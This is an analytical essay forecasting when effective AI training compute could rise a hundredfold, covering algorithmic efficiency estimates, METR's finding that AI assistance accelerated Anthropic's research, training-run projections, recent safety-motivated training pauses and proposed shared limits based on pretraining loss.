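Ivanov tried to measure how much progress doesn't show up in pretraining loss. The study covered 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model. Among models with the same loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Overall, the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress would have happened with no improvement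 in pretraining loss.

Ivanov acknowledges that this share may differ for the leading closed models. The sample is also small, at nineteen models, and some of the gain at equal loss could come from developers copying better models through distillation. Still, the result suggests that pretraining loss doesn't fully measure what a larger run improves.

Conversely, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in its trend then. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, and that this skill can improve while the loss stays the same. Both indices allow long answers, so this skill raises a model's score. According to Techkoll, METR has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports and offers the idea only as a possible explanation.

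If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI's models improved mainly through longer and better reasoning until late 2025, and then mainly through better prediction. The indices would have kept rising at about the same speed because one source of progress took over from the other. Benchmarks may also understate what the newest models can do. Very few measure whether a model can solve an open mathematical problem, for example.

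### The catch-up in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning compute could grow very quickly because it started from so little. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of all training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, which works out to roughly 250-fold to 10,000-fold a year, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year.

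Such growth adds little to total training compute at first. If a developer uses 5% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, it can increase reinforcement learning compute 20-fold before the two are equal, and its total training compute will less than double. At tenfold growth every four months, this takes a little over five months.

Developers soon can't sustain this growth. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another eight months at the same rate would multiply reinforcement learning compute by a hundred again and total training compute by about 50. No developer has enough machines for that, so reinforcement learning compute can then grow only about as fast as the rest of training compute. A developer can still devote most of its compute to reinforcement learning, but even using nine times as much for it as for pretraining would raise the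 total only fivefold from the point where the two were equal.

Early gains from reinforcement learning compute were large. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a Chinese model from January 2025, scored 10% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps, according to Epoch AI. Those steps used only a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining.

Returns will probably shrink as reinforcement learning scales up. A model learns something from every token it reads in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single reward for whether the final answer was right. Longer tasks require more computation per reward. Developers also need enough suitable tasks with checkable answers. The first increases probably improved performance so much partly because the base models already had most of the necessary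 knowledge and needed relatively little training to apply it.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. Progress on a separate METR measure, based on how long a task a model can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's alone. Progress in Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled. Some people attribute that later change to coding agents helping with AI research, but nostalgebraist suggests that it may just be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic more than a year after OpenAI. Because each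 company has sped up once, the frontier as a whole is not moving four times as fast as before.

A purely one-off boost should have faded by now, at least at OpenAI, and OpenAI's progress should have slowed again. The indices show no slowdown so far. Developers may have kept finding better methods and tasks for reinforcement learning, or gains from OpenAI's return to pretraining may have replaced the boost as it faded. If the return to pretraining is the main explanation, developers have largely used up the cheapest way to gain from more compute, and they have a stronger reason to enlarge their training runs than they had in 2025. They could avoid much of the expense of larger runs if better algorithms brought the same gains.

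## Reaching a hundredfold through better algorithms

Better algorithms raise effective compute without any new chips, so effective compute should grow a hundredfold well before training compute does. At historical growth rates, this would take about 1.7 years, until the summer of 2028. If research at Anthropic has sped up as much as METR estimated in November 2026, and leading developers keep up that pace, it could happen before the end of 2027. Both dates depend on estimates of algorithmic progress that may be very inaccurate.

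### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute developers needed in different years to reach the same result, such as a certain pretraining loss or benchmark score. If a result took 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 10^25 in 2026, efficiency tripled. "Algorithmic" is a loose label, because the measure also includes gains from better training data.

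The usual estimate of algorithmic progress in pretraining is about threefold a year. Researchers at Epoch AI fitted a scaling law with an added time trend to language models released between 2012 and 2023, and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. This excludes later gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten.

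Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured efficiency by capability instead of loss. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale, where GPT-4o has 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, since the developer had trained them all with the same methods. Only three families, all Meta's Llama models, had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

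The result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold gain a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold, and the full range is from no gain to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the highest b at each date, which raised the central estimate to ninefold a year. These models are not always the most capable, because a developer can make up for weaker methods with more compute.

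Small experiments give a much lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, efficiency improved 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. But Patel and Han used only public methods and fairly easy benchmarks, and their budget was one ten-millionth that of a 10^26 FLOP run.

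Developers catching up with an existing model improve faster because, as Epoch AI explains, they can copy the leaders' innovations and train on text from the leaders' models. A rough central figure for catching up is 20-fold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 200. The rate looks especially high when the developer of the model being matched used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Catching up affects how soon a smaller company could match Claude Fable 5, but it does little to speed up progress in the best models.

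### The calculation

If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A hundredfold rise then takes log(100) / log(15), or 1.7 years. The table repeats the calculation with slower growth in training compute and faster growth in efficiency, counting from December 2026.

| Training compute, growth per year | Efficiency, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to 100× | Date reached |
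|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× (historical trend) | 3× | 15× | 1.7 | August 2028 |
| 5× | 6× | 30× | 1.4 | April 2028 |
| 2.5× (as fast as chip sales) | 3× | 7.5× | 2.3 | March 2029 |
| 2.5× | 6× | 15× | 1.7 | August 2028 |
| 1.4× (cheaper hardware only) | 3× | 4.2× | 3.2 | February 2030 |
| None | 3× | 3× | 4.2 | February 2031 |
| None | 6× | 6× | 2.6 | July 2029 |

If efficiency really improves sixfold a year, algorithms alone would deliver a hundredfold rise by mid-2029, slightly sooner than training compute would on its historical trend. A slowdown in the hardware build-out would then matter little, but it would matter a great deal if efficiency improves only threefold a year.

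None of these combinations comes close to a hundredfold rise by the end of 2027. That would require effective compute to grow about 74-fold a year. Even if training compute grew fivefold a year, efficiency would have to improve 15-fold a year.

In Ho and colleagues' formula, a hundredfold rise in effective compute adds 0.168 × ln(100), or 0.77, to a model's capability score. OpenAI's o3, released eleven months after GPT-4o, scored 0.74 higher. By this measure, OpenAI raised effective compute about 80-fold in less than a year. It did so mostly through reinforcement learning, at a time when a little extra compute still produced large gains.

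So a hundredfold rise in effective compute may have nearly happened once already. But the conversion from capability to effective compute is very rough. The same gain in capability equals anything from a 40-fold to a nearly 500-fold rise, depending on the value of k.

The forecast therefore depends on what "effective" means. Measured by pretraining loss, a hundredfold rise means the model predicts text as well as one trained using the old methods with a hundred times the compute. Measured by capability, it only has to score as well as that model on benchmarks. The threefold rate is for loss and the sixfold rate is for capability, and recent models have improved considerably in capability at the same loss.

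### Why the rates are linked

In the table, hardware and algorithms improve independently, but researchers need compute to find better algorithms. If a developer's total compute grows 2.5-fold in a year instead of fivefold, and the share for R&D stays the same, the developer ends the year with half the R&D compute it would otherwise have had. In Ryan Greenblatt's model of software progress, which Tadepalli uses, this slows progress by 27%, reducing a threefold yearly gain in efficiency to about 2.2-fold. At that rate, a hundredfold rise in effective compute takes 2.7 years instead of the 2.3 in the table.

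Compute and algorithms have improved together, so it is also hard to tell how much each contributed. If an analyst underestimates the benefit of extra compute, the formula attributes too much of the improvement to algorithms. This is probably why Llama 3.1, which has the lowest k of the three families, gives such a high rate. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

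Some algorithmic gains also depend on scale, because certain algorithms help little or not at all in small runs and more in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might save only 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient, so the developer gets the larger gain only by scaling up. Epoch AI thinks a few such changes may account for much of the measured efficiency gain.

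That could also help explain the low rate in Patel and Han's experiments. At 10^19 FLOP, a technique that helps only in very large runs would have hardly any measurable effect.

Davidson is interested in whether AI systems could improve their own software explosively while the amount of hardware stayed almost fixed. Efficiency estimates from a period of rapid scaling would exaggerate this possibility, because part of the measured gain came from larger runs. To see how much, Davidson compares two ways to measure the same year's progress, again with invented numbers:

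1. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and its next one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency appears to have improved 3.3-fold.
2. The company then trains a smaller model with the new algorithms and the old budget of 10^25 FLOP. The old algorithms would have needed only 2.5 × 10^25 to match that one, a 2.5-fold improvement.

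If compute stops growing, only the lower rate of efficiency improvement applies. At that rate, efficiency gains alone would take 5.0 years to raise effective compute a hundredfold, compared with 3.8 years at the higher rate.

Davidson thinks the effect is small in practice, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training compute doesn't grow enough in that time to inflate the result much. That seems right for companies' internal figures, but less so for the public estimates, which compare models trained years apart with vastly different amounts of compute. Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, and say they lack the data to test this properly. The bottom rows of the table, where training compute doesn't grow, are therefore probably too optimistic. Davidson wants AI companies to publish both kinds of measurement, which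 would largely settle the question.

### What drove recent progress at Anthropic

In the December 2026 article that accompanied Anthropic's loss curve, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports similar remarks by McCandlish, who said that more efficient training lets models become more capable with the same compute or less.

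Whether algorithms accounted for most of the growth in effective compute depends on how fast training compute grew over the same period. The next table shows the algorithms' share of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. The slower rate for training compute is how fast the public record grew from GPT-4 to the end of 2026.

| Efficiency, growth per year | Share from algorithms if compute grew 5× | Share from algorithms if compute grew 2.3× |
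|---|---|---|
| 3× | 41% | 57% |
| 6× | 53% | 68% |

Kaplan's statement is therefore quite believable for a company whose training runs have grown slowly, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. It is harder to defend for the whole period since 2020, because the largest runs grew fivefold a year. Anthropic also has a reason to emphasise algorithms, since it wants lawmakers to lower the compute threshold in state safety laws.

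Nesov's guesses about the newest models fit this account. In the thread started by backslashN, Nesov suggests that pretraining methods introduced in 2026 raised effective compute about threefold. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to pretrain, a developer with the new methods could match it with 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic would then have gained about as much from a year of research as from tripling its largest run.

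Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a developer can use a huge amount of compute to find an improvement and then need very little to train a model with it. Anthropic's spending fits this description. Most of its compute goes to R&D, and apparently only a small part of that goes to final runs.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

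Algorithmic progress could outpace the build-out if AI systems now do enough of the research to speed it up. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 investigating this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One of those factors could be large-scale reinforcement learning, which nostalgebraist suggests Anthropic began using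 around that time.

The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes models from other companies. It applies mainly to what METR calls "well specified tasks" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

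Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but they give it access to their models.

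The next table applies different speed-ups to the starting rate of 15-fold a year. It assumes that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, as in Ho and colleagues' formula.

| Speed-up | Years to 100× | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | August 2028 |
| 1.1× | 1.5 | June 2028 |
| 1.4× | 1.2 | February 2028 |
| 2× | 0.85 | October 2027 |
| 2.9× | 0.59 | July 2027 |

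A doubled pace would therefore bring a hundredfold rise in effective compute by the end of 2027, using only data centres that already exist. But doubling the pace means squaring the yearly growth factor, so effective compute would have to grow at an extraordinary 225-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year, efficiency would have to improve 45-fold a year.

Nesov's guess of a threefold gain from new pretraining methods is far below that. Either reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining supplied most of the rest, or the starting rate of 15-fold was too high for Anthropic. The October 2027 date is best understood as a date for benchmark results, because a model could reach that level on benchmarks while predicting text much less well than a model from a hundredfold larger pretraining run.

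Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to produce METR's result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. Cotra estimates that they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
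2. Progress in algorithms depends on both labour and compute for experiments. If they matter equally and only labour increases, the gain in labour has to be the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas faster. To keep progress at its new pace, the boost from AI has to keep growing, and by now it may need to be around tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate a boost of about 12-fold, which is surprisingly close. They could easily be overestimating it, though, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code that adds little to the research.

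The third step matters for any extrapolation because, if AI assistance stops improving, progress should slow again as the remaining ideas get harder to find. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes this to mean that AI could be driving its own development, through recursive self-improvement (RSI), in less than a year. If so, even the October 2027 date would be too late. But METR measured only about a year of faster progress, and part of that year's gain probably had other causes.

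### How much came from research compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiments also use compute. Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company will also buy them more compute, since otherwise their extra ideas would have to wait to be tested. In Greenblatt's model, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and R&D compute for 45% if both grow by the same factor. Splitting the 80% that METR attributes to AI in the same proportions gives 44% for AI's direct help and 36% for the additional compute.

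The model also gives an estimate of how fast progress would have been without the additional compute. If AI and the compute it led Anthropic to buy explain the whole speed-up, and algorithms have been improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, then with labour alone they would have improved only 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast. Overall progress would have been about 1.4 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast, and a hundredfold rise in effective compute would come in February 2028 instead of October 2027.

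The fast growth that You found in Anthropic's compute spending partly supports this argument, since most of the money goes to R&D. But METR dates the faster progress from October 2025, before most of that increase, so extra compute can't easily explain how the acceleration began.

Tadepalli's split also assumes that Anthropic could expand its R&D compute as easily as its researchers' output grew. Chips have been scarce all year, so Anthropic may well have bought less compute than is optimal in the model. AI's direct help would then account for a larger share. The staff estimates also support this. If AI had made researchers 12 times as productive and R&D compute had grown to match, software progress would be 12 times as fast under the model, far above anything METR found. Either the staff are overestimating the effect or compute has lagged well behind labour.

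If METR is right that AI's help accounts for most of the speed-up, algorithms can keep improving quickly for a while even if new data centres open late. If Tadepalli is right, developers need ever more R&D compute to sustain that pace, so a shortage of chips would slow both training and research.

Even if Tadepalli is right, progress in algorithms doesn't depend on any single giant site. Developers can run thousands of small experiments on separate clusters, so a delay at Hyperion would hardly affect this work. An industry-wide chip shortage would affect it much more, and using AI systems as researchers would not remove that dependence, since they also run on chips.

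## Dated projections, their record and decisions to delay

Several forecasters have combined estimates of chips, power and money to project the largest training run in each year. The two projections that extend beyond 2027 reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4, in about 2029. Earlier forecasts of total computing capacity have been fairly accurate, but forecasts of the largest runs have been roughly ten times too high. OpenAI and Anthropic have started to delay some training for safety reasons, although a delay of a few weeks makes little difference to a hundredfold scale-up.

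### The largest run, year by year

The table gives training compute in FLOP. Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling gives a figure only for 2030, so the earlier entries in that column are calculated back from that figure using the study's assumed growth rate of fourfold a year.

| Year | Epoch AI, 2024 | AI 2027, April 2025 | Nesov, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
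| 2027 | 3 × 10^27 | 2–4 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 1.3 × 10^28 | | 2 × 10^28 |
| 2029 | 5 × 10^28 | | 8 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | 2 × 10^29 | | 10^29 |
| 2031 | | | 2.2 × 10^29 |

The AI 2027 scenario's training compute for 2027 is a range because its leading company finishes a 2 × 10^28 FLOP training run in March and then adds two more rounds of training by December.

Two other projections are higher. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extended current trends to a run with 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time, or 5 × 10^29 FLOP if counted from Grok 4. Epoch AI has also estimated that the US government could complete a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if it pooled private companies' chips and spent as large a share of the economy as it did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. The run would use about 32 million H100-equivalents for 90 days, nearly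 two-thirds of the world's stock at the end of 2026. There is no public sign of such a project.

The 2024 study also worked out how large a run each input would allow by 2030.

| Input | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Low end as a multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site (1–5 GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 20× |
| Power across many sites (2–45 GW) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 40× |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 120× |
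| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 200× |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 6,000× |

Latency is the unavoidable delay in each training step, which limits how many steps fit into a run of a given length. Only the two power estimates have low ends below a hundredfold increase, so on Epoch AI's most cautious figures, power was the only input that could have prevented an increase of that size.

Those power figures now look too low for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030. It assumed that the best-supplied company would get a third of that and put 80% of its share, about 8 GW, into one run. Its later projection is that American AI data centres will need 20–30 GW by late 2027, so demand could reach the level expected for 2030 more than two years early.

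Growth at single sites is less certain. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading machine in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 GW if past trends continued. Reaching 9 GW by then from Colossus 2's present size would require power to grow about 1.7-fold a year. The record has grown faster than that since 2024, but the sites planned for 2028 imply slower growth.

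### Why the projections differ

Most of the disagreement comes from how long the run lasts, which number format it uses and how many machines it gets.

| Projection | Length of run | Number format | Machines for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2–9 months, but over 300 days in one 5 GW example | 8-bit by 2030 | Up to 26% of US AI power |
| AI 2027 | 8–12 months | 16-bit | 36–40% of the leading company's compute until early 2027 |
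| Nesov, 2026 | 3 months | 8-bit | About a third of one company's compute: 1 GW for 2027 models, 3 GW for 2028, 5 GW for 2029, 11 GW for 2031 |

Epoch AI and Nesov nearly agree on how much computation a site of a given power can perform. In Epoch AI's example, a 5 GW site performs 2 × 10^29 FLOP in a little over 300 days, or about 6 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days. Nesov estimates 8 × 10^28 FLOP from 5 GW in three months.

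AI 2027's figure for March 2027 would be 4 × 10^28 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, almost seven times Nesov's figure for the same year. A factor of four comes from the length of the run, since AI 2027 has its leading company train for a whole year. Epoch AI considers runs longer than roughly nine months inefficient. It also attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, so projections that continue the past trend depend on a source of growth that is nearly exhausted.

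Number format matters most for Nesov's own series. After Anthropic's disclosure, he cut his estimate for the company's next large run from 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit to about 1.5 × 10^27 in 16-bit. The change of format accounts for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of two implies a smaller machine or a shorter run.

Nesov has not published new figures for later years. If the existing ones also fell by a factor of four, the 2029 run would use 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and the projected runs would not pass 5 × 10^28 FLOP until 2031. But developers will have a stronger reason to train in 8-bit once they have Rubin chips, so the later figures may need a smaller cut.

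### How earlier forecasts turned out

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made some of the best-known forecasts of training costs. In a 2024 interview quoted by Nesov (2024) in *Musings on LLM Scale (Jul 2024)*, he said that some models then in training cost about $1 billion, and he expected the cost to reach $10 billion or $100 billion in 2025–2026, or maybe 2027. In a later interview, summarised by Marketing AI Institute, he was a little more cautious, expecting a few billion dollars per run in 2025, possibly more than $10 billion in 2026, and ambitions to build $100 billion clusters by 2027.

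A "billion-dollar" training run could mean one on hardware that costs $1 billion to buy, or one that uses $1 billion of computing time, which would be about ten times larger. Nesov calculated that $1 billion would buy 25,000 H100s with their share of a data centre, but that using them for an 80-day run would cost only about $100 million at $2 per H100-hour.

If Amodei meant the cost of building the data center, he was about right. Colossus 2 and Abilene each cost more than $30 billion, and the 5 GW that Meta plans at Hyperion would cost about $190 billion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt. If he meant the cost of the training run, his projection was far too high. At $2 per H100-hour, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $700 million. At that rate, a $10 billion run would use about 7 × 10^27 FLOP, and a $100 billion run would use about 140 times as much compute as Grok 4's.

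By February 2026 Amodei was explaining why he could not buy compute as fast as the trend in Anthropic's revenue seemed to justify. Fortune (2026) reports that revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but that he had to commit to data centres one to two years ahead. Two years at that rate would take revenue from $10 billion to $1 trillion, but two years of fivefold growth would take it only to $250 billion. A company that had ordered $1 trillion of compute would go bankrupt in the second case, and Amodei said that even $800 billion of revenue would not save it. Buying too little is a much less costly mistake, so a cautious company will usually buy less compute than the trend seems to justify.

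AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* is easier to check because it gives its steps. It put the world's stock at 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and the real figure is probably about 50 million sold, of which 40 million are running. It projected that the leading company would spend $30–40 billion on compute in 2026, somewhat less than the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend. But it projected that a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the largest known so far, would finish in February 2026.

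The error was mainly in the assumed split of the company's compute. AI 2027 assigned 40% to training runs in 2024–2026 and 4–6% to research experiments, but experiments and other research actually took far more than final runs. If half of OpenAI's compute goes to R&D and a tenth of that goes to final runs, their share is about 5% of the total, an eighth of what the forecast assumed. The match with the eightfold error is partly luck, since xAI, not OpenAI, trained Grok 4, and somebody may have done a larger run in secret. Still, a forecaster could predict the number of chips almost perfectly and get the size of the largest run badly wrong.

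In late 2024 Nesov expected companies to have training systems of about 1 GW by the end of 2025 and to use them in 2026 to train models with 5 × 10^27 FLOP. He expected 5 GW systems, costing around $150 billion, to be ready by 2028 or possibly late 2027. These would allow runs of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, the hundredfold target.

The first part of Nesov's projection came true late, and only for the data centers. Colossus 2 came close to 1 GW in June 2026, and Abilene reached its full 0.8 GW around November. The largest known training run is still a tenth of the size Nesov expected. No single site is likely to reach 5 GW by 2028, since the largest planned for that year is 2.3 GW. A company could still reach 5 GW by linking several sites, and SpaceX's plans would allow it.

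Nesov thought OpenAI's o3 would help justify the expense because its benchmark results were so good. But those results came from reinforcement learning on an existing base model, so they gave OpenAI a reason to spend on that method first, which did not require a much larger pretraining run. Epoch AI gave this as the reason GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It expected the effect to last little more than a year, since reinforcement learning could not keep growing so fast, and thought GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 without a FLOP figure, so nobody outside the company can check this, although its falling pretraining loss fits a return to larger runs.

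Companies had other reasons to keep runs small, including the high cost of serving very large models and the gains from better algorithms. Epoch AI had argued in *What will AI look like in 2030?* that moving compute from training to serving was unlikely to slow the growth of training, because better models make serving more valuable. That may be true of training in the broad sense, which includes experiments, but the size of the largest known run did not keep growing.

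### The next run and Anthropic's delay

If Nesov's estimate of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's next large training run is right, the run will probably use about three times as much compute as Grok 4's. In 16-bit arithmetic, it would need about 480,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, or 60% of the New Carlisle site. His earlier estimate implied 12 times Grok 4's compute, which is also far below a hundredfold increase.

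Anthropic has postponed the run from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment, and better protection of the model's weights from theft, than it had at the time. It delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to improve both. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

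Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026).

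If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of 5^(6/52), or about 1.2, in six weeks. A run that starts six weeks late is therefore about 17% below the trend on any given date, which is far less than the uncertainty in any estimate of training compute. The delayed run can also use algorithmic improvements made in the meantime, which raise efficiency by about 13% in six weeks if efficiency grows threefold a year.

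The delay would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept the original end date. A 90-day run would then shrink to 48 days and, unless the company added chips, lose almost half of its compute.

Some readers doubt that Anthropic gave up much. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes asks whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on their later training anyway. This is possible, since Anthropic has three unreleased internal models from August to November. Nesov suggests in backslashN's thread that the strongest of them may already come from a new pretraining run with better methods. Jacob Young replies to Archimedes that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead. RogerDearnaley points out that the delay is only one of several sacrifices, which include moving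 researchers to safety work.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, makes a more basic criticism, that the delay would have little effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that it would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold.

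A waiting period, during which a company may not use a much more capable new AI model to improve its successors, has a larger effect in the model. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later if Anthropic kept applying this wait as AI took over more of the research. The 60–90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation would delay full automation by about two months.

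Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and the United States to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will probably take many years. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to slow development enough to manage the risks, and proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors.

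### What a longer pause would change

The next table shows how far the largest training run would fall behind its trend because of a pause, and how much the world's computing capacity would grow during the pause if construction continued at its recent pace.

| Length of pause | Shortfall at 5× a year | Growth in world capacity at 2.6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 3 months | 1.5× | 1.3× |
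| 6 months | 2.2× | 1.6× |
| 1 year | 5× | 2.6× |
| 2 years | 25× | 6.8× |

The shortfall from a pause need not last. If developers stopped only their largest runs for a year, they would have 2.6 times as much capacity when they resumed. They could then make up most of the lost growth in one step by giving the next run a larger share of that capacity. A pause that ended in 2028 might therefore hardly affect when a hundredfold run becomes possible, since the necessary machines would not have been ready much earlier.

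A pause would matter much more if it also stopped construction. Starting now, a hundredfold rise by the end of 2030 requires growth of about 3.1-fold per year. If everything, including construction, stopped for one year, the required rate for the remaining years would rise to 4.5-fold per year, and after a two-year halt it would be 9.2-fold. Restarting would also take time, because power plants and large sites have lead times of several years.

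A pause in training alone could slow construction if it lasted long enough. Companies pay for new chips with borrowed money, and lenders expect that better models will keep revenue growing. Six weeks is too short to change their minds, but a year without a new model is probably long enough, especially if competitors kept training.

### Shared limits tied to loss

If several developers want to slow down without falling behind one another, they need a common limit. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed one when he released the company's loss curve in November. Developers would agree not to go beyond a certain level, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of such a milestone was a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their step-by-step reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim,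 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

Pachocki did not give a number for the limit, but suppose it were 0.69, in the middle of the range where he expects important new abilities. OpenAI's best model is at about 0.76, and at the 2026 pace of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach the limit in about five months. Under all four earlier assumptions about irreducible loss, a hundredfold rise in effective compute from pretraining would take OpenAI to 0.68 or lower. A limit of 0.69 would therefore rule out a well-designed pretraining run of that size, but a developer could still use a hundred times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

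The first difficulty is comparing models from different companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, and shorter tokens are easier to predict. If one model has a loss of 0.8 on tokens averaging four characters and another has 0.6 on tokens averaging three, both have a loss of 0.2 per character and predict the text equally well, but a limit on loss per token would stop the second model's training sooner. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of test data would solve most of this problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could create such a dataset fairly easily.

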